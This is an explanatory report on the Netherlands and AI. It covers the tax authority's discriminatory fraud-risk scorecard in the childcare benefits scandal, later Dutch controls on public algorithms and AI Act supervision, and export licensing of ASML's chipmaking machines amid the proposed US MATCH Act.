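# The Netherlands and AI: the childcare benefits scandal, ASML's export controls and military AI diplomacy

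## The childcare benefits scandal: selecting people for fraud checks by algorithm

The Netherlands is an EU member state with about 18 million inhabitants. It is relevant to AI policy because its tax authority used an algorithm to score families during a benefits scandal, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and because Dutch diplomats started the main summit series on military AI. In the childcare benefits scandal (toeslagenaffaire), the tax authority (Belastingdienst) wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed their childcare benefit.

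Dutch cabinets are coalitions that answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, which can question ministers and withdraw its confidence. Childcare benefit covers part of the cost of registered daycare for parents who work or study, with the largest share of costs covered for those with the lowest incomes. The tax authority paid the benefit in advance and settled it later, so parents who had received too much owed money back. It used an algorithm to rank applications and select which ones officials should check. The algorithm was a scorecard that added up points, much like those lenders use to assess borrowers, rather than advanced AI. Its effect on a family depended on what officials did with the highest-ranked applications.

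### How the risk classification model scored applications

The tax authority introduced its risk classification model in 2013. The most detailed account of it is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, which the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP) published in July 2020 after a tip in April 2017. AP investigators visited the tax authority's offices twice, took statements from staff and obtained eight scorecards dating from March 2016 to April 2019.

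The model was trained on past applications that the tax authority had classed as correct or incorrect. Training compared the two groups on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare, and produced a scorecard that assigned points to each indicator. Every month the model added up the points for each application to give a risk score between 0 and 1, with 1 as the highest risk. According to the tax authority, an application had to score on several indicators at once to rank near the top.

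A staff member told the AP that the 100 highest-scoring applications each month went to officials for a manual check. But the benefits department said in a written statement that officials in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring ones below that. Both accounts could be true if few applications scored above 0.8, but the number of families selected remains uncertain.

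The official could see the data the parent had entered and could contact the parent, but could not see the indicators behind the score. The tax authority itself said that the official "does not know why the system selects a case". The tax authority usually then requested documents, and it could withhold payment until someone had reviewed them.

The scorecards suggest that the model learned through ordinary periodic retraining. From time to time, the tax authority added new examples of correct and incorrect applications, retrained the model and got a new scorecard, with some indicators added and others removed. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a human rights analysis of the model, instead describes it as a black box that learned "independently and autonomously". The tax authority kept no documentation of training before March 2016, so the AP could not verify what earlier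 versions contained.

### Citizenship and proxies

One of the indicators was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", which the model derived from the applicant's nationality in government records. It counted a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch and did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. On the May 2018 scorecard, one answer scored 8 points and the other minus 1. Missing and unknown nationalities also scored 8. The director of the benefits department told the AP that not being Dutch raised the risk, so the 8 points presumably went to foreign applicants.

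The finance minister later explained that the indicator was included in the model because of the results of earlier checks. This is a weak basis, because a model trained on the errors officials found also reflects where they looked. If they had checked foreign parents more often, they would have recorded more errors among them even if all parents made mistakes at the same rate. The missing documentation makes it hard to tell whether this happened.

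The model stopped using the indicator in October 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. The AP objected to the indicator on legal grounds, judging the use of citizenship both discriminatory and unnecessary. Nationality matters for childcare benefit only because a foreign parent must live in the country lawfully. The AP considered the use of citizenship unnecessary because a less intrusive indicator could have shown directly whether the applicant was Dutch, was an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality, or held a valid residence permit.

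Even after citizenship is removed, a scorecard can still select people partly by background through proxies. A proxy is a seemingly neutral characteristic, such as a postcode, that correlates with a protected one, such as ethnicity. If people of one background live mostly in certain districts, points for the district work partly as points for the background, even if nobody intends this. Reading a scorecard will not always reveal a proxy, so a better test is to compare how often people from different groups are selected.

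The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, compared selection rates for applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that the tax authority was up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for a check as other parents. Many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens, and the model treated them as such, so proxies for descent may well explain part of the gap. The difference in selection rates cannot prove this on its own, since error rates may also have differed between the groups.

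The two main investigators of the model reached different conclusions about ethnicity. The AP found discrimination by nationality but could not establish that the tax authority had processed data on ethnicity. Amnesty calls the practice ethnic profiling, arguing that international law treats nationality as one component of ethnicity. The government replied to Amnesty that asking about citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. The scorecards are enough to refute that reply, whether or not nationality counts as part of ethnicity.

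### Group investigations and the blacklist

Parents could also come under suspicion without the model. In the spring of 2013 Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had collected benefits through false addresses, and the tax authority set up a team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), to find people who organised large-scale fraud. In practice it often investigated a childcare agency and then went after all the agency's customers. Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) describes how the tax authority stopped the benefits of whole groups before checking individual parents. Senior officials spoke of an "80/20" approach, in which 80% of a group would be at fault and 20% innocent, but they had no figures to support that ratio.

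The National Ombudsman's 2017 investigation of the best-known case, CAF 11, covered 232 families. The tax authority continued the case even after it had consulted the fiscal investigation service and the public prosecutor and concluded that the childcare agency had committed no fraud. The benefits department was also under financial pressure, because it received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by reducing wrongful payments. Its management worked to meet this target until 2019.

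In its searches for organised fraud, the tax authority used nationality more crudely than in the model. After a fraud signal in 2014 concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, it retrieved data on every Ghanaian national who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013. The search returned 6,074 applicants for childcare benefit, some of whom may also have been Dutch citizens. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021): €750,000 for keeping the second nationality of Dutch citizens on file, €1 million for the citizenship indicator and €1 million for the use of nationality in searches for organised fraud. It set the amounts high partly because the tax authority had misled it. In July 2017 the head of the organisation denied that it held data on dual nationality or selected people by nationality, and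 this was corrected only in April 2019.

The tax authority also kept a blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), on which staff recorded suspicions of fraud. About 270,000 people were on it, many without knowing and some for no good reason. The AP fined the minister a further €3.7 million over the blacklist in April 2022.

### From a small error to a large debt

The tax authority applied an all-or-nothing reading of the law to parents, however they had come to its attention. If a signature was missing or a parent had paid too little of the compulsory contribution, it set the benefit for the entire year at zero and demanded all of it back.

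The statute did not require the tax authority to reclaim the full benefit from parents who had paid no contribution. In 2009 the authority asked the state's lawyer whether it could do so. The lawyer advised assessing each case individually, saw room for a proportional approach and said the strict reading, which meant reclaiming everything, could be argued. The tax authority chose the strict reading and defended it in court. The Council of State, the highest administrative court in such cases, let it stand. Frans Weekers, the state secretary responsible for the tax authority, at first wanted to collect only the missing contribution in one large case. After a ruling in December 2012, his officials told him that the law left no alternative to reclaiming everything, and he gave way.

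Suppose a year of childcare costs €11,000 and a parent receives €10,000 in benefit. The parent must contribute the remaining €1,000 but pays only €900, so the childcare provider is €100 short.

| | All-or-nothing recovery | Proportional recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare costs paid | €10,900 of €11,000 | €10,900 of €11,000 |
| Benefit the parent may keep | €0 | €9,909 |
| Debt to the tax authority | €10,000 | €91 |

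The proportional column scales the benefit to the share of the costs that the parent paid, about 99.1%. In 2014, tax officials proposed a simpler variant that would have collected only the missing €100, but officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs, which was responsible for the policy, did not want to change the rules. The strict reading hit poor families hardest because they received the largest benefits and so had the most to repay.

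The collection rules made the debt harder to repay. Parents could normally ask for a personal payment plan, with instalments that fitted their income and no active collection after two years. The tax authority refused such a plan if it suspected intent or gross negligence. The parent then had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, or about €417 a month in the example. Parents who fell behind risked the seizure of their car or the forced sale of their home. According to Amnesty International, the tax authority applied this label of intent or gross negligence by default to supposed fraudsters who owed more than €3,000. All-or-nothing recovery alone would push the parent in the example past that threshold. According to internal notes from 2019, the tax authority refused about two thirds of all requests on this ground, often because a parent had reported too late that childcare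 had ended.

### How much of the harm came from the algorithm

Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal. Its FAQ, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines*, adds that risk profiling was one error among many and that nobody knows how many people the model affected. Amnesty worked from official documents and interviewed no victims. The parents' files did not record why the system had picked them.

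A rough calculation supports its caution. At 100 applications a month, the model would have sent about 3,100 to officials in the 31 months for which the AP could document the citizenship indicator. At the same rate, it would have sent 8,400 from 2013 through 2019. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. The 0.8 rule could make the model's share larger, and not everyone who came forward had a valid claim, but the model would have needed a much higher selection rate to account for most of the cases.

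The tax authority also settled on all-or-nothing recovery before the model existed, and the policy harmed parents in group investigations, where no risk score was involved. Under proportional recovery, the parent in the example would have faced only a request for documents and a bill for €91. The director of the benefits department defended the model as a way to catch mistakes before they grew into large repayments.

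The model still helped determine which families faced the harsh rules, partly on the basis of citizenship. It also flagged parents without giving a reason, so neither they nor officials could examine the basis for the suspicion. The law, the courts and the recovery policy seem to explain most of the scale of the harm, while the algorithm explains part of its distribution among families. It is impossible to say how much without individual families' selection records.

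### Parliament's findings and the fall of the cabinet

*Ongekend onrecht* is the report of a parliamentary questioning (parlementaire ondervraging), a short procedure with public hearings under oath. The Tweede Kamer set up the committee on 2 July 2020 and wanted a report before Christmas. The committee heard ministers, senior officials and other insiders over two weeks in November and reported on 17 December. It had to find out what ministers and top officials had known about the hard line on fraud, and why that approach had lasted so long. Its remit excluded lower-ranking officials and compensation after November 2019. It also excluded blacklists and risk profiles that included nationality, so the report is a poor source on the algorithm.

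The lower house's committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed all three branches. Cabinet and parliament had passed a law without a hardship clause. The Council of State had advised including one in 2004, but the cabinet feared that exceptions would slow down a mass process. The tax authority had treated simple mistakes as fraud, and the administrative courts had for years upheld a stricter approach than the law required. The committee also found that ministers had repeatedly given parliament late, incomplete or incorrect information. In September 2017, weeks after the Ombudsman had criticised the CAF 11 case, state secretary Eric Wiebes signed off on an answer telling the lower house that there was no sign of unnecessary harm to parents. He later called that answer idiotic under oath.

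Prime minister Mark Rutte's third cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021 and stayed on as a caretaker. Rutte sent parliament his reply to the committee the same day, and Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021) came with a decision on lump-sum compensation.

The lower house later held a full parliamentary inquiry (parlementaire enquête), its most powerful investigative tool. Like the questioning of 2020, the inquiry heard witnesses under oath, but it had far more time and covered fraud policy and public services in general, not only childcare benefit. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") was the title of its report of 26 February 2024 (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2024). At the presentation, the committee's chair quoted a mother whom the tax authority had ordered to repay €125,000 (van Nispen, *Speech Michiel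 van Nispen*, 2024).

### Compensation

The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the tax authority had wrongly accused of fraud, and more to those with larger losses. By June 2021, according to Amnesty International, 19,000 of the 42,000 parents who had come forward had received at least that amount. The operation was still at an early stage, but it was already delayed because the agencies cooperated badly, political demands kept changing and the procedure was nearly unworkable. Amnesty also objected that the scheme offered nothing specifically for discrimination.

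Money does not repair all of the damage. Some families caught up in the scandal also lost custody of their children. In *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), the commission on these cases (Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen) listed disrupted relationships between children and parents among the lasting consequences.

The tax authority has also not finished repairing its data protection. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) interviewed 32 people for *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst*, a letter of 24 March 2026. The AP saw clear improvement, but staff still did not know who settles disagreements over how to interpret privacy law, and the tax authority had no central overview of the work still needed to comply.

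### SyRI and the Hague ruling

Before the AP reported on childcare benefit, a court stopped another Dutch system for finding fraud. SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) linked personal data from different parts of government to look for welfare, tax and labour fraud. Municipalities and agencies could jointly ask the Ministry of Social Affairs to run it on a chosen area. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, benefits, housing, education and debts. A separate bureau replaced names with codes, combined the files and compared them with a risk model. It restored identities only where the model found a match, and ministry analysts reviewed those cases before sending a risk report to the agencies. A report was grounds for an investigation but did not automatically lead to a sanction.

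A group of civil rights organisations sued the state, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology to fight welfare fraud, but found that the law failed to strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting people's privacy. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, even from the court, so outsiders could not check how a risk report came about. The law also did not require the state to tell residents that it had processed their data. The court saw a danger of discrimination too, because the state had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

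The state did not appeal. The ruling did not affect the risk classification model, because that model was based on different legislation. The AP did not make public how the model worked until five months later.

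## How Dutch public algorithms are tested, registered and supervised

Dutch public bodies that want to use an algorithm on citizens now face several controls, most introduced after the benefits scandal. They can assess the system's effect on human rights, test it for bias and describe it in a public register, and they answer to a supervisor. Data protection law requires a privacy assessment for risky uses of personal data, but the controls designed for algorithms are still largely voluntary. The EU's AI Act will make some of them compulsory, although the Netherlands has not yet passed the law that gives its supervisors their powers under the Act.

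### Assessing a system before use

The best-known assessment is the IAMA (Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes), a questionnaire that researchers at Utrecht University wrote for the Ministry of the Interior in 2021. Managers, lawyers, data scientists and future users complete it together. They first explain why they want an algorithm and on what legal basis, then examine the data and the model, and describe what officials will do with the output. In the final part, they identify which human rights the system would affect and how seriously. They must also ask whether the system works, whether a milder method would be enough and whether the benefit justifies the harm. The tax authority would have struggled to defend its citizenship indicator against these questions.

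In 2022 the lower house asked the government to require an assessment such as the IAMA for algorithms that evaluate people or help to decide about them, but the IAMA remained a recommended tool. The ministry's online guidance, the Algoritmekader, lists it alongside other tools and arranges legal requirements and recommended measures by stage, from design to retirement. The guidance creates no duties of its own. Public bodies must meet the requirements of existing law but can skip the recommended measures.

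The AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in education, employment, public benefits and policing. Public bodies that use these systems will have to assess their impact on fundamental rights. In April 2026 the government published a draft of the Dutch implementing act, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, which would let supervisors fine organisations that fail to carry out this assessment. According to Conventus Law, a legal publisher, the government added no national requirements to those in the AI Act.

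### Testing for bias: Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check with fairness as an explicit aim. It scored new applications for social assistance and flagged those that officials should investigate. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in 2025.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic so that staff can see what raised or lowered a score. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including earlier benefit applications, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and avoided postcodes because these could act as proxies. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so it learned from people whom officials had already chosen to investigate. The tax authority's model had the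 same weakness.

The developers tested for bias by comparing, across groups, how often the model flagged applicants who had done nothing wrong. The first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens, even though it did not use nationality. The developers then reweighted the training data, changing how much cases from each group influenced the model. In their tests, this removed most of the gap.

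In 2023 Amsterdam tried the corrected model on real applications. It was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and its bias had reversed, so Dutch citizens and women were now more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city ended the project that November.

The reversal may have happened because new applicants differed from the people in the old investigations, so a correction that suited the old group did not suit the new one. Small numbers could also have contributed. Either way, a bias test on historical data was not enough to show how the model would treat new applicants. The city found the problem because it measured again during the pilot, so it could stop before the model went into regular use.

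Rotterdam used a welfare model for several years before outsiders examined it closely. The model ranked about 30,000 recipients on 315 characteristics. The city suspended it in 2021 after its audit office warned of biased outcomes. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED later obtained the model and found that being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score.

The student grant agency DUO used a simpler risk profile from 2012 to 2023 to find students who falsely claimed to live away from their parents. The profile assigned higher risk to younger students, vocational students and those who lived close to their parents. In 2023, journalists found that nearly all the accused students in the court cases they studied had a migration background, and later research confirmed that the profile disproportionately selected these students. The government apologised and set aside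 €61 million in 2024 to repay more than 10,000 students.

### The algorithm register

The national algorithm register is a public website that opened in December 2022. Public bodies use it to explain an algorithm's purpose, legal basis, data and risks, and the role of the officials who work with it. They write the entries themselves, and no general law requires them to publish any. The AI Act will require public bodies to register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database.

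The register held more than a thousand entries by the end of 2025, but its completeness is hard to judge because there is no full list of the algorithms in use. The best measurement comes from a 2024 survey by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), in which 70 central government organisations reported 433 AI systems. Only 5% of these appeared in the register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. Some of the systems were still experiments, and the survey did not cover municipalities, so the 5% does not measure the completeness of the register as a whole.

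The upper house, the Eerste Kamer, raised the audit with the government (*Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2025). In an earlier exchange, the government had said it expected ministries to report any prohibited AI practices by the end of January 2025 and their high-risk systems in February. Asked whether it could force a ministry to switch off an undesirable system, the government pointed to the AI Act supervision it was still setting up.

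### What the data protection authority can do now

Since 2023 the AP has had a separate directorate for coordinating algorithm supervision (Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes), which tracks risks across sectors, brings supervisors together and publishes regular risk reports. In October 2025 the AP reported on a test of four chatbots as voting aids. It gave them profiles of voters whose views matched particular parties, and in more than half of cases the chatbots named one of the same two parties first. A year later the AP warned of possible risks in debt collectors' growing use of AI, according to Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026).

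The directorate's coordinating role does not include the power to impose penalties. The AP's enforcement powers come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows it to fine organisations and order them to stop processing personal data. The AP also supervises some organisations more closely, including the tax authority, which has been under a special supervision arrangement since 2024. In November 2026 the government sent parliament the AP's assessment of the period up to mid-2026 (1848.nl's *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026)).

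The AP's case against Clearview AI shows the limits of these powers. The American company collected billions of face photos from the internet and sold a service that identifies people by comparing a photo with its database. In September 2024 the AP fined it €30.5 million for building an illegal database that included Dutch people, and threatened up to €5.1 million in further penalties if the violations continued. It also warned that Dutch organisations may not use the service.

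Clearview did not object to the decision, so it lost the right to appeal. But it had no office in the EU and maintained that the GDPR did not apply to it. The AP could establish the violation and deter Dutch customers, but it had no easy way to collect the fine or make the company delete the photos. The AP said it would examine whether it could hold the directors personally liable. The AI Act now also bans untargeted scraping of facial images, which makes the rule clearer but does not make fines easier to collect abroad.

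The Rathenau Institute, which advises parliament on technology, had already called for stronger supervision of digital technology in *Opwaarderen* (2017). It argued that attention to privacy and security left other public values unprotected. The AP's coordinating task, whose budget is set to shrink, partly meets that call because it covers discrimination and arbitrary treatment as well as privacy.

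### Ten supervisors for the AI Act

In *Opgave AI* (2021), the WRR, the government's scientific council, called AI a "system technology" that, like electricity and the combustion engine, would change society as a whole. It said government needed to embed AI in society. The cabinet used the same term in the letter of 20 April 2026 that presented its plan for supervising the AI Act, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2026).

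The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. For most other systems, each member state must appoint market surveillance authorities, which check whether AI systems comply with the Act and can take action against those that do not. The Dutch cabinet wants to appoint ten. The examples below show how it would divide the work.

| AI system | Proposed supervisor |
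|---|---|
| Tool that ranks job applicants | AP |
| Model that helps decide who receives a public benefit | AP |
| Bank's model for assessing borrowers | AFM (financial markets authority) and DNB (central bank) |
| AI in a medical device that needs outside certification | IGJ (health inspectorate) |
| AI in industrial machinery that needs outside certification | NLA (labour inspectorate) |
| High-risk AI that an ordinary court uses in its judicial work | Procurator general at the Supreme Court |

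The AP would supervise most high-risk uses, including those in education, policing and migration. It would also enforce nearly all the Act's bans, but the AFM would handle cases where financial institutions manipulate customers or exploit their vulnerabilities. The remaining authorities are the inspectorates for digital infrastructure (RDI), transport and consumer products, and the president of the Council of State's judicial division, who would supervise that court's systems.

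The RDI would be the central contact point and share coordination with the AP. The draft law formally assigns both tasks to the economics minister, presumably because the RDI is an inspectorate within the ministry and acts on the minister's behalf.

The cabinet wants to keep AI supervision separate from privacy supervision within the AP. Under the draft, one board member other than the chair would be responsible for AI, and the board could not take decisions on the AI Act without that member's vote. AI and privacy staff would also work separately, except in support services. This would keep AI supervision from being absorbed into privacy work, but it may make cases such as Clearview harder to handle, because the same database can violate both the AI Act and privacy law.

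The draft would allow inspectors from most of these authorities to obtain an AI system under a false identity and, with a judge's permission, enter a home without the resident's consent. The authorities could impose fines up to the maximum in the AI Act, which for prohibited practices is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The two judicial supervisors would not have these powers, because the Act requires supervision to respect the courts' independence.

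Some harmful algorithms will fall outside the AI Act. A model trained on past cases, such as Smart Check, probably counts as AI, but DUO's profile probably would not, because people wrote its few rules by hand. The ten supervisors could not use the Act against it, though privacy and equal treatment law would still apply.

### The case for spreading supervision, and parliament's objections

The supervisors had helped to design this division. After consulting the others, the AP and the RDI delivered their final advice, RDI's *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland* (2024), in November 2024. The cabinet says it largely followed this advice. The AP and the RDI mainly argued that a hospital supplier or a bank should deal with the supervisor it already knows, which understands its sector. They also wanted to avoid two authorities checking the same product. Where no obvious supervisor existed,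 they recommended the AP so that several organisations would not each have to build up AI expertise.

Much of the spread of supervision also follows from the AI Act, which assigns regulated products and financial institutions to their existing supervisors unless a country has good reasons to deviate. A single Dutch AI authority would have needed such reasons, and the cabinet saw none.

Five parties questioned the plan in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026). The liberal-conservative VVD complained that the cabinet had explained how it would spread supervision but had not properly explained why. The Christian democratic CDA asked how companies and citizens would know where to turn, and the right-wing JA21 asked who would decide when two supervisors disagreed.

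The draft law partly addresses JA21's objection. It would require the authorities to sign a public cooperation agreement and aim to interpret the Act's terms uniformly. The AP and the minister would coordinate and could develop shared expertise and technical facilities. But these provisions rely on agreement, and neither coordinator could overrule another supervisor, so the objection still seems well founded.

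Concern about fragmentation extends beyond the AI Act. In a November 2026 debate, MPs from left to right called for stronger central direction of digital policy, with AI camera glasses as an example of how responsibilities are scattered (Reijner (2026), in *Toenemend gemor in Kamer over gebrekkige digitale regie*).

Parties also objected to the delay. The left-wing PRO called it part of a pattern of late digital legislation, and the VVD asked whether the European Commission might reprimand the Netherlands. The cabinet had acknowledged in April that the law would probably come too late, and said it had accepted this to design the supervision carefully. It noted that the AI Act applies directly even without a Dutch law, and expected negotiations in Brussels to postpone some of the Act's deadlines.

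That defence holds better for the duties of companies and public bodies than for enforcement. The new supervisors receive their formal task and powers only when the Dutch law takes effect. Until then they must rely on older laws. The AP, for example, can act against unlawful use of personal data, and the consumer authority ACM can act against algorithms that mislead consumers.

### An unfinished bill and a shrinking budget

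The public consultation on the bill opened on 20 April 2026 and ran for six weeks, while supervisors and advisory bodies examined whether the plan was workable. The Raad voor de rechtspraak (2026), the council for the judiciary, was one of the bodies that gave advice. After revising the bill, the cabinet must send it to the Council of State for further advice. The cabinet can then submit the bill to the lower house, but only once it has found all the money needed. Both houses must approve the bill.

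In April the future supervisors were still estimating their costs, and the cabinet had not decided whether they would get extra money or have to cut back on other work. The centrist D66, PRO and the CDA warned that supervisors might be given new duties without the means to carry them out.

The AP's budget supports that concern. According to *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026), the AP will receive €56.8 million in 2027, €3.1 million less than in 2026. The cut is smaller than the government had planned a year earlier, but the budget is due to fall to €49.4 million by 2030. The AP says it needs €100 million. In 2025 it received more than 13,500 privacy complaints and tips, 75% more than the year before, according to *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ontvangt veel klachten over camera's* (van Trigt, 2026). It already struggles to handle complaints on time.

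On 17 November 2026 three MPs put forward a revised motion, the Tweede Kamer's *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s* (2026), stating that the government had not yet reserved funds for supervision from 2028 onward. They pointed out that the AI Act requires member states to give their supervisors sufficient resources. The motion asks the government to work out what supervision requires and to inform the lower house before the 2027 spring budget memorandum.

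## How the Netherlands controls exports of ASML's chipmaking machines

The Dutch state also influences AI through hardware. ASML, based in Veldhoven, makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. To export its advanced machines outside the EU, it needs a licence from the Dutch government, whose decisions therefore affect which countries can produce the chips that train and run AI models. The United States wants tighter limits on sales to China, and Congress is considering a bill that would impose them if the Dutch government refuses.

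### Why one company's machines matter so much

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a mask onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Finer patterns fit more transistors on a chip, which can then do more calculations with the same amount of energy. This formula gives the smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

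The numerical aperture measures the range of angles over which the lenses or mirrors gather light. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, such as mask design, and 0.3 is a realistic value. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines have a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines have a much smaller aperture, but they print far finer patterns because their wavelength is so short.

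| Machine | Calculation | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 0.3 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 | about 43 nm |
| EUV | 0.3 × 13.5 nm ÷ 0.33 | about 12 nm |

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, which producers of the most advanced AI chips, such as TSMC in Taiwan, depend on. Nikon of Japan also sells immersion DUV machines, but ASML dominates that market too.

A chipmaker without EUV can print features smaller than 43 nanometres by exposing the same layer several times. The first exposure prints lines with wide gaps, and the next one prints more lines in the gaps. Ideally, two exposures bring the feature size down to about 21 nanometres and four bring it to about 11, slightly smaller than a single EUV exposure can print. But each extra exposure takes more masks and machine time, which makes the chips more expensive. It must also line up almost perfectly with the previous one,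 so more chips fail.

Chinese factories accept that cost. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), this method lets Huawei make its Ascend AI chips, and Chinese factories probably run more than 300 of ASML's DUV machines. The machines need regular calibration, spare parts and software updates, so the dispute is about maintenance as well as new sales.

### How the government decides on a licence

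EUV machines need an export licence because they are on the EU's list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The list largely follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate such controls. ASML submits its licence applications to the customs service's import and export office (CDIU), and the minister for foreign trade is responsible for the decision.

Immersion DUV machines fell just outside that list. It covered machines that use a wavelength below 193 nanometres or can print features of 45 nanometres or less. The list's formula for feature size, which set k1 at 0.35, gives 50 nanometres for immersion DUV. The Netherlands therefore needed its own rule, and the government used Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security.

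The Dutch rule applies to every destination outside the EU and does not name China. The minister assesses each application separately. In 2023 the government said the policy aimed to keep Dutch technology out of unwanted military uses, avoid strategic dependence on other countries and preserve the Dutch technological lead. Since early 2025 the government has left most of ASML's sales to China out of its published figures on dual-use exports, so outsiders cannot work out how often the minister refuses applications.

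Customers can keep machines they already own when a new licence requirement takes effect. ASML can still maintain them, but needs a licence for any parts, software or technical knowledge the rules cover. The government can therefore restrict maintenance without a formal ban by refusing these licences or letting them expire.

### From EUV to older DUV machines

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. The Dutch government licensed a first sale in 2018 but let the licence lapse in 2019 under heavy American pressure.

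Chinese chipmakers instead bought DUV machines, which did not yet need a Dutch export licence. On 1 September 2023, the Netherlands began requiring export licences for the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and later immersion models. The rule identified these machines partly by how precisely they align one exposure with the next, the property that matters most for repeated exposures. It also covered some equipment for depositing thin layers on wafers. On 1 January 2024, ASML announced that the government had partly withdrawn a licence for two newer models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i.

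On 7 September 2024 the Dutch government extended the licence requirement to two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The United States had already restricted their export to advanced Chinese factories, on the grounds that they contained American technology. The main effect of the Dutch extension was that ASML now applied to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licences to export these models. On 1 April 2025 the Netherlands added certain measuring and inspection equipment, which factories use to find faults in wafers. ASML expected no further effect on its business.

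These steps reduced what Chinese customers could buy, but China still accounted for 33% of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

### What the MATCH Act would change

American legislators from both parties want to replace this case-by-case approach with near-automatic refusal. A bill before Congress, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), would give allies that supply chipmaking equipment 150 days to adopt controls with the same practical effect as American controls. The US government could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was already taking concrete steps. If the bill became law in late December 2026, the Netherlands would have until late May 2027, or late August with the extension.

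The table compares the current Dutch rules with the Senate version of April 2026.

| | Dutch rules | MATCH Act, Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| New immersion DUV machines for China | Licence, decided case by case | Licence, with a policy of refusal |
| Maintenance in China | Licence for the parts, software and knowledge that the rules cover | Licence for all servicing, including remote help and training, with a policy of refusal |
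| Foreign-owned factories in China | Licence, as for other customers | Exempt from the countrywide controls if they existed when the bill became law |

The bill would also cut off almost all equipment and servicing to factories of named Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. Chinese makers of chip equipment would face the same ban.

If an ally missed the deadline, the US Commerce Department would have to control that country's machines directly. It would rely on the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the United States claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. The Senate text would cover any product with more than zero American content. ASML's machines could hardly escape this rule, since its San Diego subsidiary makes light sources for them. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* lists fines, seizure of assets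 and loss of access to American technology as possible penalties for a company that ignored the rule.

The House version became milder in April. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* describes an amendment that still requires licences for servicing the named companies' factories but drops the presumption that they will be refused. Another change removed a countrywide ban on a type of etching tool, but Freifeld reported for Reuters that the countrywide restriction on immersion DUV machines remained.

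The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April 2026, and in July senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House passed its version of the defence bill by only 216 votes to 212, a week after Democrats had blocked the Senate version over the war in Iran. On 5 December legislators were still trying to get the MATCH Act into the final defence bill before the holiday recess, according to 葉 (2026) in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. If Congress does not pass the act before the new Congress takes office in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

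### The arguments for and against

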